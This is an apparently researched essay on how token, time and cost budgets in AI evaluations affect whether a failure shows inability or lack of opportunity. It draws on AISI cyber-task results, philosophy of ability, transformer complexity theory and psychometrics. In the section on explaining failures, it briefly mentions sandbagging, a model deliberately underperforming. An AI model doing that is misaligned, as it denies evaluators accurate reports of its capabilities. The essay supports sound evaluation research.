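# Time, Token and Compute Budgets in AI Evaluation: When Failure Shows Inability and When It Shows Lack of Opportunity

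## What an evaluation budget is and why it raises a question about ability

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a task and scores the result. Every evaluation stops at some point, and a budget is any limit that determines when. It may cap the text the system processes, the time it runs, the steps or attempts it gets, or the money it spends. Budgets matter most for agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a command line, because an agent can nearly always continue a little longer. An agent that fails within its budget may lack the ability to do the task, or it may have the ability but need a larger budget to use it.

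The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a suite of hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. Six of the tasks would take an expert more than an estimated eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results with each attempt capped at 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt as well.

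When one of the capped attempts failed, the software most likely stopped the agent partway through the attack, and the scorer entered a zero. That zero shows only that GPT-5.5 did not finish within 2.5 million tokens on that occasion. GPT-5.5 was able to do the task, since it succeeded every time with more tokens. AISI knew this because it ran the task again without the cap. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, point out that many evaluations still report one score at one modest budget. A reader who sees a zero in such an evaluation cannot tell whether the model was unable to do the task or ran out of tokens.

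### How a language model works through a task

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model writes one token at a time, and each one requires computation, so a token count is a rough measure of test-time compute (also called inference compute), which is the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and those reasoning tokens count as output even if the user never sees them.

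A model can only write text, so to act it needs a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model reasons and then writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format, for example to run a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back. Each reply from the model is one turn. The loop repeats until the model submits a final answer or the scaffold ends the attempt.

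A run is one attempt at one task, from start to stop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the attempt a "trial" and its record a "transcript" or "trajectory", while many papers use "trajectory" for the attempt itself. According to the guide, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A score of zero can therefore come from a weak scaffold as well as from a weak model.

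The model keeps nothing between turns, so the scaffold has to resend the history each time. The context window is the most text a model can refer to at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's newer models and 200,000 for its older ones. A long run exceeds either limit. Scaffolds handle this with context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary so that work can continue. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, had the model summarise its own earlier turns whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. The summary may leave out details the agent needs later.

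### The kinds of limit, and why one does not convert into another

Inspect, the evaluation software that AISI publishes, lets evaluators cap clock time, turns, messages, tokens and cost, according to *Setting Limits* in its documentation. Evaluators also limit the number of separate runs per task and the number of answers an agent may submit within a run. When a run reaches one of Inspect's limits, the software ends it and scores the work done so far, "nearly always" as incorrect.

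These limits look like different units for one quantity, as miles and kilometres are. They are not, and a small invented run shows why. Suppose the task description takes up 1,000 tokens, and each turn adds another 1,000 to the history, half of them written by the model and half returned by tools. At turn *n* the model reads 1,000*n* tokens and writes 500. After *N* turns it has read 500*N*(*N* + 1) tokens in total and written 500*N*. For a run of 100 turns that makes 5.05 million tokens read and 50,000 written, and the size of the run depends on what the evaluator counts:

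| Measure | Size of the same run |
| --- | --- |
| Turns | 100 |
| Output tokens only | 50,000 |
| All tokens, input and output | 5.1 million |
| A tenth of the input plus all the output | 555,000 |
| Cost, paying full price for re-read text | $10.60 |
| Cost, paying the cached price for re-read text | about $1.25 |
| Writing time at 50 tokens a second | 17 minutes |
| Writing time at 125 tokens a second | 7 minutes |

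The dollar figures use the sample prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in AISI's documentation. They differ because of caching, which lets a provider store text that the model has already processed and charge far less when the next turn sends it again. Caching doesn't change the token count. At the sample prices, a million fresh input tokens cost $2 and a million cached ones cost 10 cents.

Inspect counts all tokens by default, but it can also cap output tokens alone or a weighted mix like the one in the table. A cap of 2.5 million on all tokens would end the invented run at about its seventieth turn, when the model had written some 35,000 tokens. The same cap on output tokens would allow 5,000 turns, with a good deal of compaction along the way. Two evaluators could therefore both report "a budget of 2.5 million tokens" even though one allowed about seventy times as many turns as the other.

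Total tokens also grow faster than turns as a run gets longer. Because the model re-reads the whole history at each turn, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total tokens, at least until compaction starts to shorten that history. Evaluators of SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark, cap runs at between 50 and 250 turns. To put published limits on a common scale, McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert that range to between 473,000 and 16 million total tokens. The highest cap therefore allows five times as many turns as the lowest, but more than thirty times as many tokens.

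Under a limit on clock time, an agent's result can depend on how fast the provider serves the model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a setting that delivers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with no change in its capabilities, at a higher price. An agent that could write 180,000 tokens in an hour at the standard speed could write up to 450,000 at the faster one, which might turn a failure into a success under a one-hour limit. Under a spending limit, the faster setting might instead make success less likely. OpenAI's *Fast mode* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the standard rate, so a fixed sum would buy half as many tokens.

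The clock also runs while the model is waiting, such as when a provider rejects a request because of heavy traffic or a command hangs. Inspect therefore offers a second kind of time limit that excludes most waiting. AISI's example of a 15-minute limit also stops any single command after three minutes, so one stuck command cannot use up the whole allowance.

Even a plain token count depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with a new tokenizer, it warned that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before. At the upper end, a given token cap holds about a quarter less text. An evaluator who gives the old and new models the same token cap may therefore be allowing the new one less text.

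### One long run or several short ones

Budgets differ in how they are divided among runs as well as in size. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes serial spending, where the whole budget goes into one long run, from parallel spending, which splits it over several shorter independent runs. An evaluator with ten million tokens could use them for one run of ten million or ten runs of one million each. A long run gives the agent room to explore and to notice and fix a mistake, while several short runs let it start again, which helps when an early mistake is hard to undo.

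The usual score for parallel runs is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The catch is that *p* itself depends on how much each attempt may spend. Imagine a task that an agent solves half the time with ten million tokens and a tenth of the time with one million. Ten short runs then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, which beats the single long run. Now imagine a task that nobody could finish in under three million tokens. Each short run has no chance, and neither do ten of them, while the long run may well succeed. The total is the same in both cases. A failure at "ten million tokens" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator divided them. (The formula also takes for granted that somebody can recognise the successful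 attempt among the failures, which is easy when a program can check the answer and much harder when it cannot.)

### Why evaluators set limits at all

Evaluations need some limit because an agent can get stuck with no realistic prospect of finishing, and without a cap it would keep running indefinitely. A larger budget also helps less and less when, as AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes, the extra steps only prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or gone down a fruitless path.

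Cost is the most obvious reason, though a single run is often inexpensive. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million total tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. But repeated runs add up. At $10 each, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model, or $35,500 for ten models. Very long tasks can be expensive even to run once. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, one run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Epoch AI now limits each attempt on its public leaderboard to 10 billion tokens or seven days, whichever runs out first, so the 19-day run would have been cut off.

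Staff time is also limited. People have to maintain the test machines and read the records, often before a release date the evaluator did not choose.

Limits also make comparison possible. AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare this year's models with last year's, and it accepts that the cap understates what the models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often on the suite that AISI can no longer estimate how long a task they can manage. A tight budget is therefore reasonable for following a trend but not for finding out the most a model could do, and the same number is often used for both.

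### Three explanations of a failure

A recorded zero has three possible explanations. The model may have been unable to do the task. It may have been able to do it, but the evaluator gave it too small a budget. Or it may have stopped, or never seriously tried, although budget remained.

The third possibility takes several forms. A model may submit a wrong answer early and stop. It may refuse the task. When the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI jointly tested several models' hacking skills, they switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to reduce refusals and measure the most those models could do (CAISI, 2026). A model may also hold back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may keep submitting essentially the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit up to 999 answers in a run, but ended the run once a second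 model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. They recorded these runs separately from those that had used up their tokens.

How a run ended does not show which explanation is right. An agent that repeats one hopeless approach until its tokens run out has hit the limit, but a larger limit would not have helped. An agent that gives up with most of its budget left may have run out of ideas, in which case the first explanation applies, not the third. Whether a budget is enough also depends on how the evaluator lets the agent use it, since a budget that is ample for one long run can be useless when split across ten short runs. In philosophers' terms, the model lacks an ability under the first explanation and lacks only the opportunity to use one under the second. It is far from obvious whether a token limit restricts ability or opportunity.

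## Whether a budget belongs to the ability or to the opportunity

Philosophers have long argued about a version of this question. In *Ifs and Cans* (1956), J. L. Austin discusses a colleague's example of a man who read *Persuasion* in bed last night but could, someone remarks, have read *Emma*. If he reads English well but there was no copy of *Emma* in the house, he had the ability but lacked the opportunity. Austin also considers a tennis player who gets a high, easy ball but is no good at the smash, and so has the opportunity without the ability. The word "can" sometimes refers only to ability and sometimes only to opportunity, but in what Austin calls its "all-in" sense it covers both.

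An evaluation tests the all-in sense. To succeed, a model needs both the ability and the opportunity, so a failure shows only that it lacked at least one of them. If tokens are like the copy of *Emma*, then GPT-5.5 was able to do AISI's sixth long task all along, and the cap of 2.5 million tokens only took away the opportunity. But perhaps doing the task in so few tokens is more like being good at the smash, in which case the capped runs revealed something that GPT-5.5 cannot do.

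### General and specific ability

Later writers draw a related distinction between general and specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates it with two trained tennis players, one at the service line with racket and ball, the other miles from any court with neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player on the court has the specific ability, the ability to serve here and now. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) quotes Alfred Mele, who defines a general ability as the kind people ascribe to someone even when they know that the person has no opportunity to use it at the time.

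Neither one success nor one failure is enough to show whether someone has a general ability. In Anthony Kenny's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and cannot do it again. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a language model's capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items, since a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer.

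On Jaster's account, an agent has the ability to do something if and only if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. We still have to settle which situations are relevant and what proportion is enough. Suppose Fred has often done handstands but has just broken his arm. To judge his general ability, we hold his muscles and sense of balance fixed and let the rest vary, including the state of his arm. To judge his specific ability, we hold the broken arm fixed too, and he no longer succeeds in enough of the situations to have that ability.

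Abilities also come in degrees on this account. One agent may succeed more often than another, or perform better when she succeeds. Jaster combines frequency and quality in a weighted sum, with weights that depend on what matters to the people asking. Those people also set how high the sum must be for an agent to count as having the ability. Someone who has driven twice in her life can truly say "I can drive" when a car needs moving across an empty parking lot, and truly deny it when the car has to cross a crowded city.

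A token cap seems at first to take away an opportunity, as the missing racket does. The evaluator's software sets the cap, and the same model runs elsewhere without it, so a judgement about the model's general ability should let the cap vary. The context window is harder to set aside because it largely comes with the model wherever it runs. Jaster agrees with Kenny that an opportunity is external to the agent, but adds that what counts as external can shift with the context. She finds it unclear whether someone with a broken leg lacks an opportunity or is merely unable to take one.

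### Two runners, and a third

A runner who finds the gate to the track locked and goes home hasn't shown that she can't run a mile, because she had no opportunity to try. Another runner has the track all afternoon, tries to run a mile in four minutes and takes six. She can't run a four-minute mile, and a longer afternoon wouldn't help, because the four minutes are part of the feat. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, whom Jaster also quotes, gives the example of a typist who claims to type sixty words a minute. If she gets two minutes for the sixty words, she is no longer doing what she claimed she could do.

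Time on the track is an opportunity for the runner at the gate, but for the runner who took six minutes, the ability in question includes finishing within a set time. A token cap can likewise limit the opportunity or be part of the ability, depending on whether it comes from the evaluator or the task. AISI's hacking tasks require only a completed attack, so their token cap comes from the evaluator. If the question were whether an agent can finish the attack before the defenders shut down the machine an hour later, the one-hour limit would be part of the task.

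Now suppose the groundskeeper lets a runner start a mile and closes the track after four minutes. If she needs six minutes, she doesn't finish, and it seems fair to say that he took away her opportunity to run a mile. But a runner who needs three minutes and fifty seconds would have finished before the track closed, and so would have lost no opportunity. Whether a given amount of time gives an agent enough opportunity therefore depends on how fast the agent is.

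Most token caps limit a model's opportunity to finish a task. A model that keeps failing under a cap may well be able to finish with more tokens, so its failures don't show that it can't do the task. They do show that it needed too many tokens to finish within the cap, where another model might have succeeded.

### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) extend the philosophical debate to language models. They propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions (the prompt, the tools, and the way the software picks each token) under which, across a range of test questions, the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task.

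A model can count as "trying" here without having an inner will. Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test: the output should change when the substance of the question changes and stay the same when only the wording does. A model that answers "57" to 23 + 34 because it is adding will give a different answer to 24 + 34, but will still answer 57 if the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will fail this test, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

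Their evaluation procedure discards outputs in which the model was not trying and measures how often it succeeds in the rest. This removes refusals. A run that the software stops halfway through an attack presumably stays in, since every step was directed at the attack. It then counts as a failed attempt under one set of background conditions.

The account sets no limit on the time or tokens that the "if it tried" clause allows. The definition requires only that some suitable set of conditions exists. When Harding and Sharadin describe testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, they list the time he gets with each vase among the background conditions, along with the lighting. On that reading, a budget is part of the opportunity, and a model that would reliably succeed with a billion tokens has the capability today, even if no one ever pays for them.

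Reliable success under any budget therefore shows that a model has an ability, but failure can never quite show that it lacks one, because the procedure requires that no set of conditions brings reliable success, and an evaluator can only try a few. Harding and Sharadin also recommend comparing models by giving each one the conditions under which it does best. That could mean a different budget for each model, unlike AISI's single cap.

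They do allow a narrower kind of claim, about what a model can do in the setting where people use it. Their example is a chatbot behind a perfect content filter. The model keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, but it lacks the "deployment-specific" ability. A product that stopped every run at 100,000 tokens would have the same effect on long tasks.

### Four objections to treating budget as opportunity

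If any budget is allowed, the account credits systems with far too many abilities. A program that writes out every possible string of text in order and submits each one to a checker will eventually solve any task whose solution a program can check, without any grasp of hacking or mathematics. For a twenty-token solution drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would have to try up to 10^100 candidates. Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. They argue that it lacks nearly every ability, because its successes are flukes and its outputs do not depend on what it is asked.

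That answer doesn't rule out the enumerating program, though. With a checker attached, the program's final answer changes when the task changes but not when only the wording does, so it passes the behavioural test for trying. (Harding and Sharadin grant that this test is only one option, and that a better one might examine the model's internals.) A simpler reply is to drop the word "any". Nobody can run 10^100 guesses, so an ability claim that specifies a feasible budget excludes the program without any theory of trying, but it also makes the budget part of the claim.

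Another objection is that a model without reasoning tokens can't think the problem through, which is different from being kept from acting, as a runner is by a locked gate. Harding and Sharadin themselves hold that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps before it answers, doesn't affect whether the model tries but raises the chance that trying leads to success. If opportunity has to be external, the model's own reasoning doesn't seem to count as opportunity. The objection is strengthened by results in the theory of computation on the limits of what a model can work out when it must answer at once.

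The best reply comes from Jaster, who argues that a general ability depends on the agent's stable features, and that whether those features are internal is secondary. General abilities survive many internal impairments as well as external ones. When we ask whether a mathematician can solve a certain puzzle, we usually disregard the fact that she is under the influence of a drug this afternoon. An evaluator's cap is not a stable feature of the model. So even if the objector is right that "opportunity" is the wrong word for reasoning tokens, it is a mistake to infer from failure under a cap that the model lacks the general ability.

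The comparison with the drug is imperfect because the mathematician has a sober state, which shows what she is like when nothing is wrong, whereas a model has no natural amount of reasoning. Somebody chooses whether it gets a thousand tokens or a million, and nothing about the model makes one budget normal and the other an impairment.

In a long run, extra time also helps an agent only if it can remember what it has tried, notice that a plan is failing and drop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Ellen Fridland thinks this sort of "strategic control" separates skills from other abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple calculation to show that a model can be much better at individual steps than at whole problems. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets five in a row right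 about 0.24% of the time. At 70% per step, the figure is about 17%.

Even if all of this is true, failures under a small budget are no more informative. Using a long time well is a skill that training may create, though extra tokens alone don't. But the skill only shows over a long time. Stopping a marathon runner after two kilometres reveals nothing about her stamina. The objection therefore shows that we can't infer from a model running out of tokens that it would have succeeded with more, but it doesn't support concluding that the model was unable.

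The calculation also assumes a single pass with no corrections. If something caught every wrong step and the budget allowed up to ten tries per step, the same model, with a 30% chance of being right on each try, would get through all five steps about 87% of the time.

However, the model may not be what catches the wrong steps, and this raises the hardest objection to answer. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function its parameters compute, and treat the software around it as background. They also suggest that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model, and that a complicated enough scaffold in effect creates a new model. A model with a hundred samples, a checker and a scaffold may then be a different system from the model alone. If the larger system succeeds where the model failed, the failure could still have been an accurate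 result about the model.

Another of Kenny's examples, a pack of cards, shows how much a checker can contribute. A person cannot reliably draw a red card from a face-down pack in one draw. If she can look at each card and draw again whenever it is black, she is certain to have a red one by the twenty-seventh draw from an ordinary pack. Her skill at drawing cards has not changed, but she now has a budget of draws and a way to tell when to stop.

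An evaluator can deal with this by stating which system the claim is about and then identifying what changed between the failure and the success. When AISI removed the cap on its sixth task, it reported no other change, so it is natural to credit the same agent with both results. Even here, it can be unclear whether the agent is the same, because context compaction may come into play only in long runs. When the extra budget consists of more samples plus a checker, it matters whether the people who would use the model have such a checker. An evaluator can also run a second model in the same scaffold with the same budget and checker. If the second model fails where the original succeeded, the difference must come from the models.

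### Ability as a relation

These replies rescue the opportunity reading only by saying how much budget, for which system. It seems better to put those things into the ability claim from the start. A claim of the form "the model can do this task" then becomes a relation between four things:

Model *M* can do task *T* within budget *B* at reliability *r* if and only if P(*M* succeeds at *T* | *B*) ≥ *r*.

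Here *M* means the model plus a stated scaffold and any checker. *B* includes how the budget is split between runs.

The form has precedents in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Fara analyses the ability to do something "in circumstances C" rather than ability outright, and on an approach that goes back to David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, the truth of a "can" sentence depends on which facts the context holds constant. Machine-learning researchers use similar definitions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability relative to a set of questions, a set of prompts and a baseline that the model must beat. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, defines it as the probability of success given a stated condition. In that paper, the model receives correct answers to the earlier steps of a task, false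 answers or none, but the condition could also be a budget.

Wang and colleagues come closest to making the budget explicit. They call a task feasible for a model if a single sample succeeds at least one time in eight, because eight samples will then contain at least one correct answer on average. They treat the model as incapable if its success rate is below about 2.3%, the highest rate that is statistically plausible after 128 failures in a row. They call tasks in between transitional. The threshold for "feasible" depends on the choice of eight samples. With a hundred samples, a model with a 1% success rate would produce one correct answer on average, but Wang and colleagues count that rate as incapacity.

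The imagined agent described earlier solves a task in 10% of runs of one million tokens and 50% of runs of ten million. Suppose also that a program can recognise a correct solution among several runs.

| Budget | Chance of success | Able at 50% reliability? | Able at 80% reliability? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run of 1 million tokens | 10% | No | No |
| One run of 10 million tokens | 50% | Yes | No |
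| Ten runs of 1 million tokens, with a checker | 65% | Yes | No |
| Ten runs of 10 million tokens, with a checker | 99.9% | Yes | Yes |

Suppose two evaluators both require 50% reliability in a single run. One allows a million tokens and reports that the model can't do the task. The other allows ten million and reports that it can. Both are right, and their reports no longer seem to conflict once each evaluator names the budget. If the first evaluator had made only five runs, there would have been a 59% chance of seeing no success at all, and the evaluator might easily have concluded that the model cannot do the task.

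If extra budget does no harm, which is not always true, an agent that can do a task within some budget can do it just as reliably within a larger one. It also follows that an agent that cannot do a task within some budget cannot do it within a smaller one. For example, an agent that cannot do a task within 2.5 million tokens cannot do it within one million, but might be able to do it within ten million.

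According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, John Maier takes a general ability to be a pattern of options, where an option is an act open to the agent at a particular time. For budgets, the corresponding pattern is the capability curve, which gives the model's score at each budget it might have. On this view, an evaluation at one budget samples one point of the general ability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects to the Lewis–Kratzer approach because it makes an agent's abilities depend on the speaker's interests. The relational form avoids this objection because each row of the table gives a fact about the agent that is true whoever asks. People's interests affect only which row they need.

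The proposal can't determine which row of the table to use. It sets no budget at which a model counts as simply able or unable, and it doesn't say whether to measure the budget in tokens, hours or money. Those choices depend on what the answer is for. A company that wants to hand a job to an agent needs the budget it would actually spend, while a researcher following a trend needs the same budget every year. For harmful capabilities, the required reliability may also be much lower, since Harding and Sharadin note that evaluators may care whether the model does the harmful thing in any situation at all. The top row applies to a help desk that gives its agent one run of a million tokens per customer, and the bottom row applies to an attacker who can pay for a hundred million tokens and can tell when an attack has worked.

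## What computing theory and timed human tests show about time limits

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that a small budget rules out success whatever the model has learned. The proofs concern the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, it works on every position in the text at once, and each position can gather information from others. A longer text therefore adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers. A model with 60 layers does 60 rounds of work before its next token, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand. To do more rounds, it has to write a token and read it back in.

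### What a transformer can solve when it answers at once

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, made this limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. They proved that a transformer without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays the same however long the input is, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The gates may compute AND, OR, NOT and majority (whether more than half the inputs are 1). Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. Averaging over many positions requires majority gates, and the full circuit has a fixed depth because the number of layers is fixed.

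TC⁰ contains problems such as counting, sorting and multiplication, but it probably doesn't contain the problem of finding the final order of five cups after a list of *n* instructions. The cups start in a row, ABCDE. The instruction *front* moves the first cup to third place, and *back* moves the last cup to third place. For example, *front*, *back*, *front* changes ABCDE to BCADE, then BCEAD, then CEBAD. The order of the instructions matters, since *front* then *back* gives BCEAD but *back* then *front* gives BEACD.

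A person would write down the row after each instruction. A model that must answer at once has to combine all *n* instructions within its layers. It could combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand instructions. But the number of rounds grows with the list, and most complexity theorists believe that no fixed number is enough for lists of every length. The problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer that answers at once can track the cups correctly for every list. Tracking a dial that turns by a given amount at each step is much easier, because the order of the turns doesn't matter and the model can add them up.

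### What reasoning tokens add

In a later paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the class of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering.

| Reasoning tokens for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Some multiple of log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
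| Some multiple of *n* | Every problem a finite-state machine can solve, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

(For the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal had proved a slightly weaker limit. The table follows the tighter one in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.)

The construction for the cups follows what a person would do. Each reasoning token encodes the current row. To write the next one, the model reads the last row it wrote, uses attention to find the next instruction, and looks up the result. This takes a fixed number of layers however long the list is, so *n* instructions need about *n* tokens. The same idea extends to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each token records what changed in one step of the machine, and the model reconstructs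 the machine's memory from these records.

Their general result is a pair of inclusions:

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ T̃IME(*n*² + *t*(*n*)²).

Here TIME(*t*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, CoT(*t*) is the set that a transformer can solve with *t* reasoning tokens, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The classical time hierarchy theorem, which *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) traces to Hartmanis and Stearns, shows that Turing machines can solve strictly more problems when given sufficiently more time. Together with the relation above, this implies that transformers can keep solving more problems as the number of tokens grows. With *n*² tokens, a transformer can't solve anything that needs much more than *n*⁴ time. Some problems need more than that but can be solved in *n*⁵ time, so a transformer can solve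 them with *n*⁵ tokens but not with *n*². The same argument works for any higher power.

### What the proofs assume

The upper-limit results assume that the model stores each internal number with a precision that grows only logarithmically with text length. Real models use a fixed precision, which is more restrictive. The constructions showing what reasoning tokens make possible need more assumptions: idealised attention that averages exactly over the best-matching positions, a rule that each position sees earlier positions but not itself, and a slightly generalised version of the step that rescales numbers between layers.

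The argument from the time hierarchy theorem doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but the claim about the cups does, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. That could change soon. In November, Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described a run of AI proofs about the limits of computation and wrote that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP, the field's most famous conjecture, was not far off.

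Other results avoid relying on the conjecture by assuming a weaker transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) assumes that each attention head, the part of a layer that selects where to gather information, looks at only one position. To decide whether a path of arrows leads from one point in a network to another, such a transformer needs at least a constant multiple of *E* log *V* reasoning tokens, where *E* is the number of arrows and *V* the number of points. Small transformers trained to write chains of about that length solved the task perfectly on networks of 5 to 35 points.

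### How trained models compare with the theory

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a problem like the cups, with sixty possible rows and sixty possible rearrangements at each step. Models that wrote down the row after every step got every list length right, up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced this reasoning with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to answer at once could keep track for at most about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

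The researchers also tested Qwen3 models, a family of openly available language models, on the problem written in words. With full reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter version got 62% right on lists of four steps and 29% on lists of eight. Without reasoning, no model got more than 3% at any length. Reasoning helped only once the cap reached 512 tokens.

The theory doesn't explain all of these results. Without reasoning, the Qwen3 models did just as badly on a version of the task where, as with the dial, order doesn't matter. A transformer can in principle solve that version at once, so their failure there must come from what they had learned. A transformer with the right weights could also solve lists of more than eight steps in a few dozen tokens. On those lists, no Qwen3 model got more than 7.5% right, even with its full reasoning of thousands of tokens.

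So the theory supports only the conclusion that, for some tasks, a token cap makes it impossible for any fixed set of weights to succeed on every input. It gives no reason to think that a particular trained model would succeed without the cap. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their constructions don't show that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps well.

The theory doesn't establish the input length at which failure begins, either. A cap of 2.5 million tokens is a constant, so for long enough inputs it leaves a model inside TC⁰. But 2.5 million passes through the network is a lot of computation, and a hacking task may be far shorter than the length at which the limit applies. The proofs also concern a model working without tools. If the list were already in a file, an agent with a command line could write and run a ten-line program to track the cups, which might take a few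 hundred tokens regardless of the list's length.

Reasoning tokens can matter even when a problem can be solved without them. Deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones is a problem in TC⁰, so a transformer could in principle do it in one pass. But it is very hard to train a transformer to do it that way. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a much better learning guarantee when the model may write intermediate steps. A model may therefore fail without reasoning tokens because a one-pass solution was hard to learn, even when one exists.

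This partly supports the objection that reasoning tokens aren't an opportunity in the way an unlocked gate is. On a task like the cups, no amount of training could enable the model to answer immediately and correctly for every list, so it would be odd to say that it had the ability and only lacked the opportunity to use it. The relational form handles this case more easily, since the same model may be able to do the task within 10,000 tokens but not within ten.

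The theory also applies to how a budget is divided. *Let Me Think!* (2025) compares one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over many short ones on the task of working out which points in a network are connected. On some of these problems, a single chain that is long enough gets the answer right, but under a standard conjecture the vote does barely better than a coin toss, even when the number of short chains grows as a fixed power of the problem's size.

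### Speed tests and power tests

None of these proofs tells an evaluator whether one particular failure came from the limit. People who design tests for humans have worked on that practical problem for decades. In *Theory of Mental Tests* (1950), the psychologist Harold Gulliksen split the number of questions a person fails to get right, *X*, into those answered wrongly or skipped, *W*, and those never reached, *U*:

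*X* = *W* + *U*.

In a pure speed test, the questions are so easy that the number of wrong answers, *W*, is zero, and scores depend only on how far people get. In a pure power test, everyone reaches every question, so the number of unreached questions, *U*, is zero, and scores depend only on whether people can answer. Most timed tests fall between the two. Psychometricians call a test speeded when its time limit affects the scores, which is a problem if the test is meant to measure something other than speed.

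An AI evaluation that scores unfinished runs as zero also adds *W* and *U* together, so a model that scores 60% may have submitted wrong answers on the remaining 40% of tasks or run out of tokens on all of that 40%.

Test designers use rough rules to decide whether a time limit matters. Under a common one from the Educational Testing Service, a test is essentially unspeeded if at least 80% of test takers reach the last question and virtually everyone reaches three quarters of the questions. Gulliksen instead compared the spread of *U* across test takers with the spread of *X*. If the spread of *U* is relatively small, the limit has little effect on how people rank, but it can still affect their scores. If everyone fails to reach the last ten questions, for example, *U* has no spread, although everyone might have scored higher with more time.

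Both rules can miss the effect of a limit because people respond to the clock. Someone running out of time may guess at the last ten questions, and then *U* is zero even though the limit lowered their score a lot. Others hurry from the start and make mistakes throughout. An agent that knows how many tokens it has left might also submit a hasty answer before reaching the cap, so counting only the runs that hit the cap can understate the cap's effect.

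### Estimating speed and ability separately

The same person usually makes more mistakes when working faster, which is known as the speed–accuracy trade-off. This applies within each person, so it doesn't imply that fast people are less accurate than slow ones. Someone who knows the material well may be both faster and more accurate than everyone else, and would still do worse if rushed.

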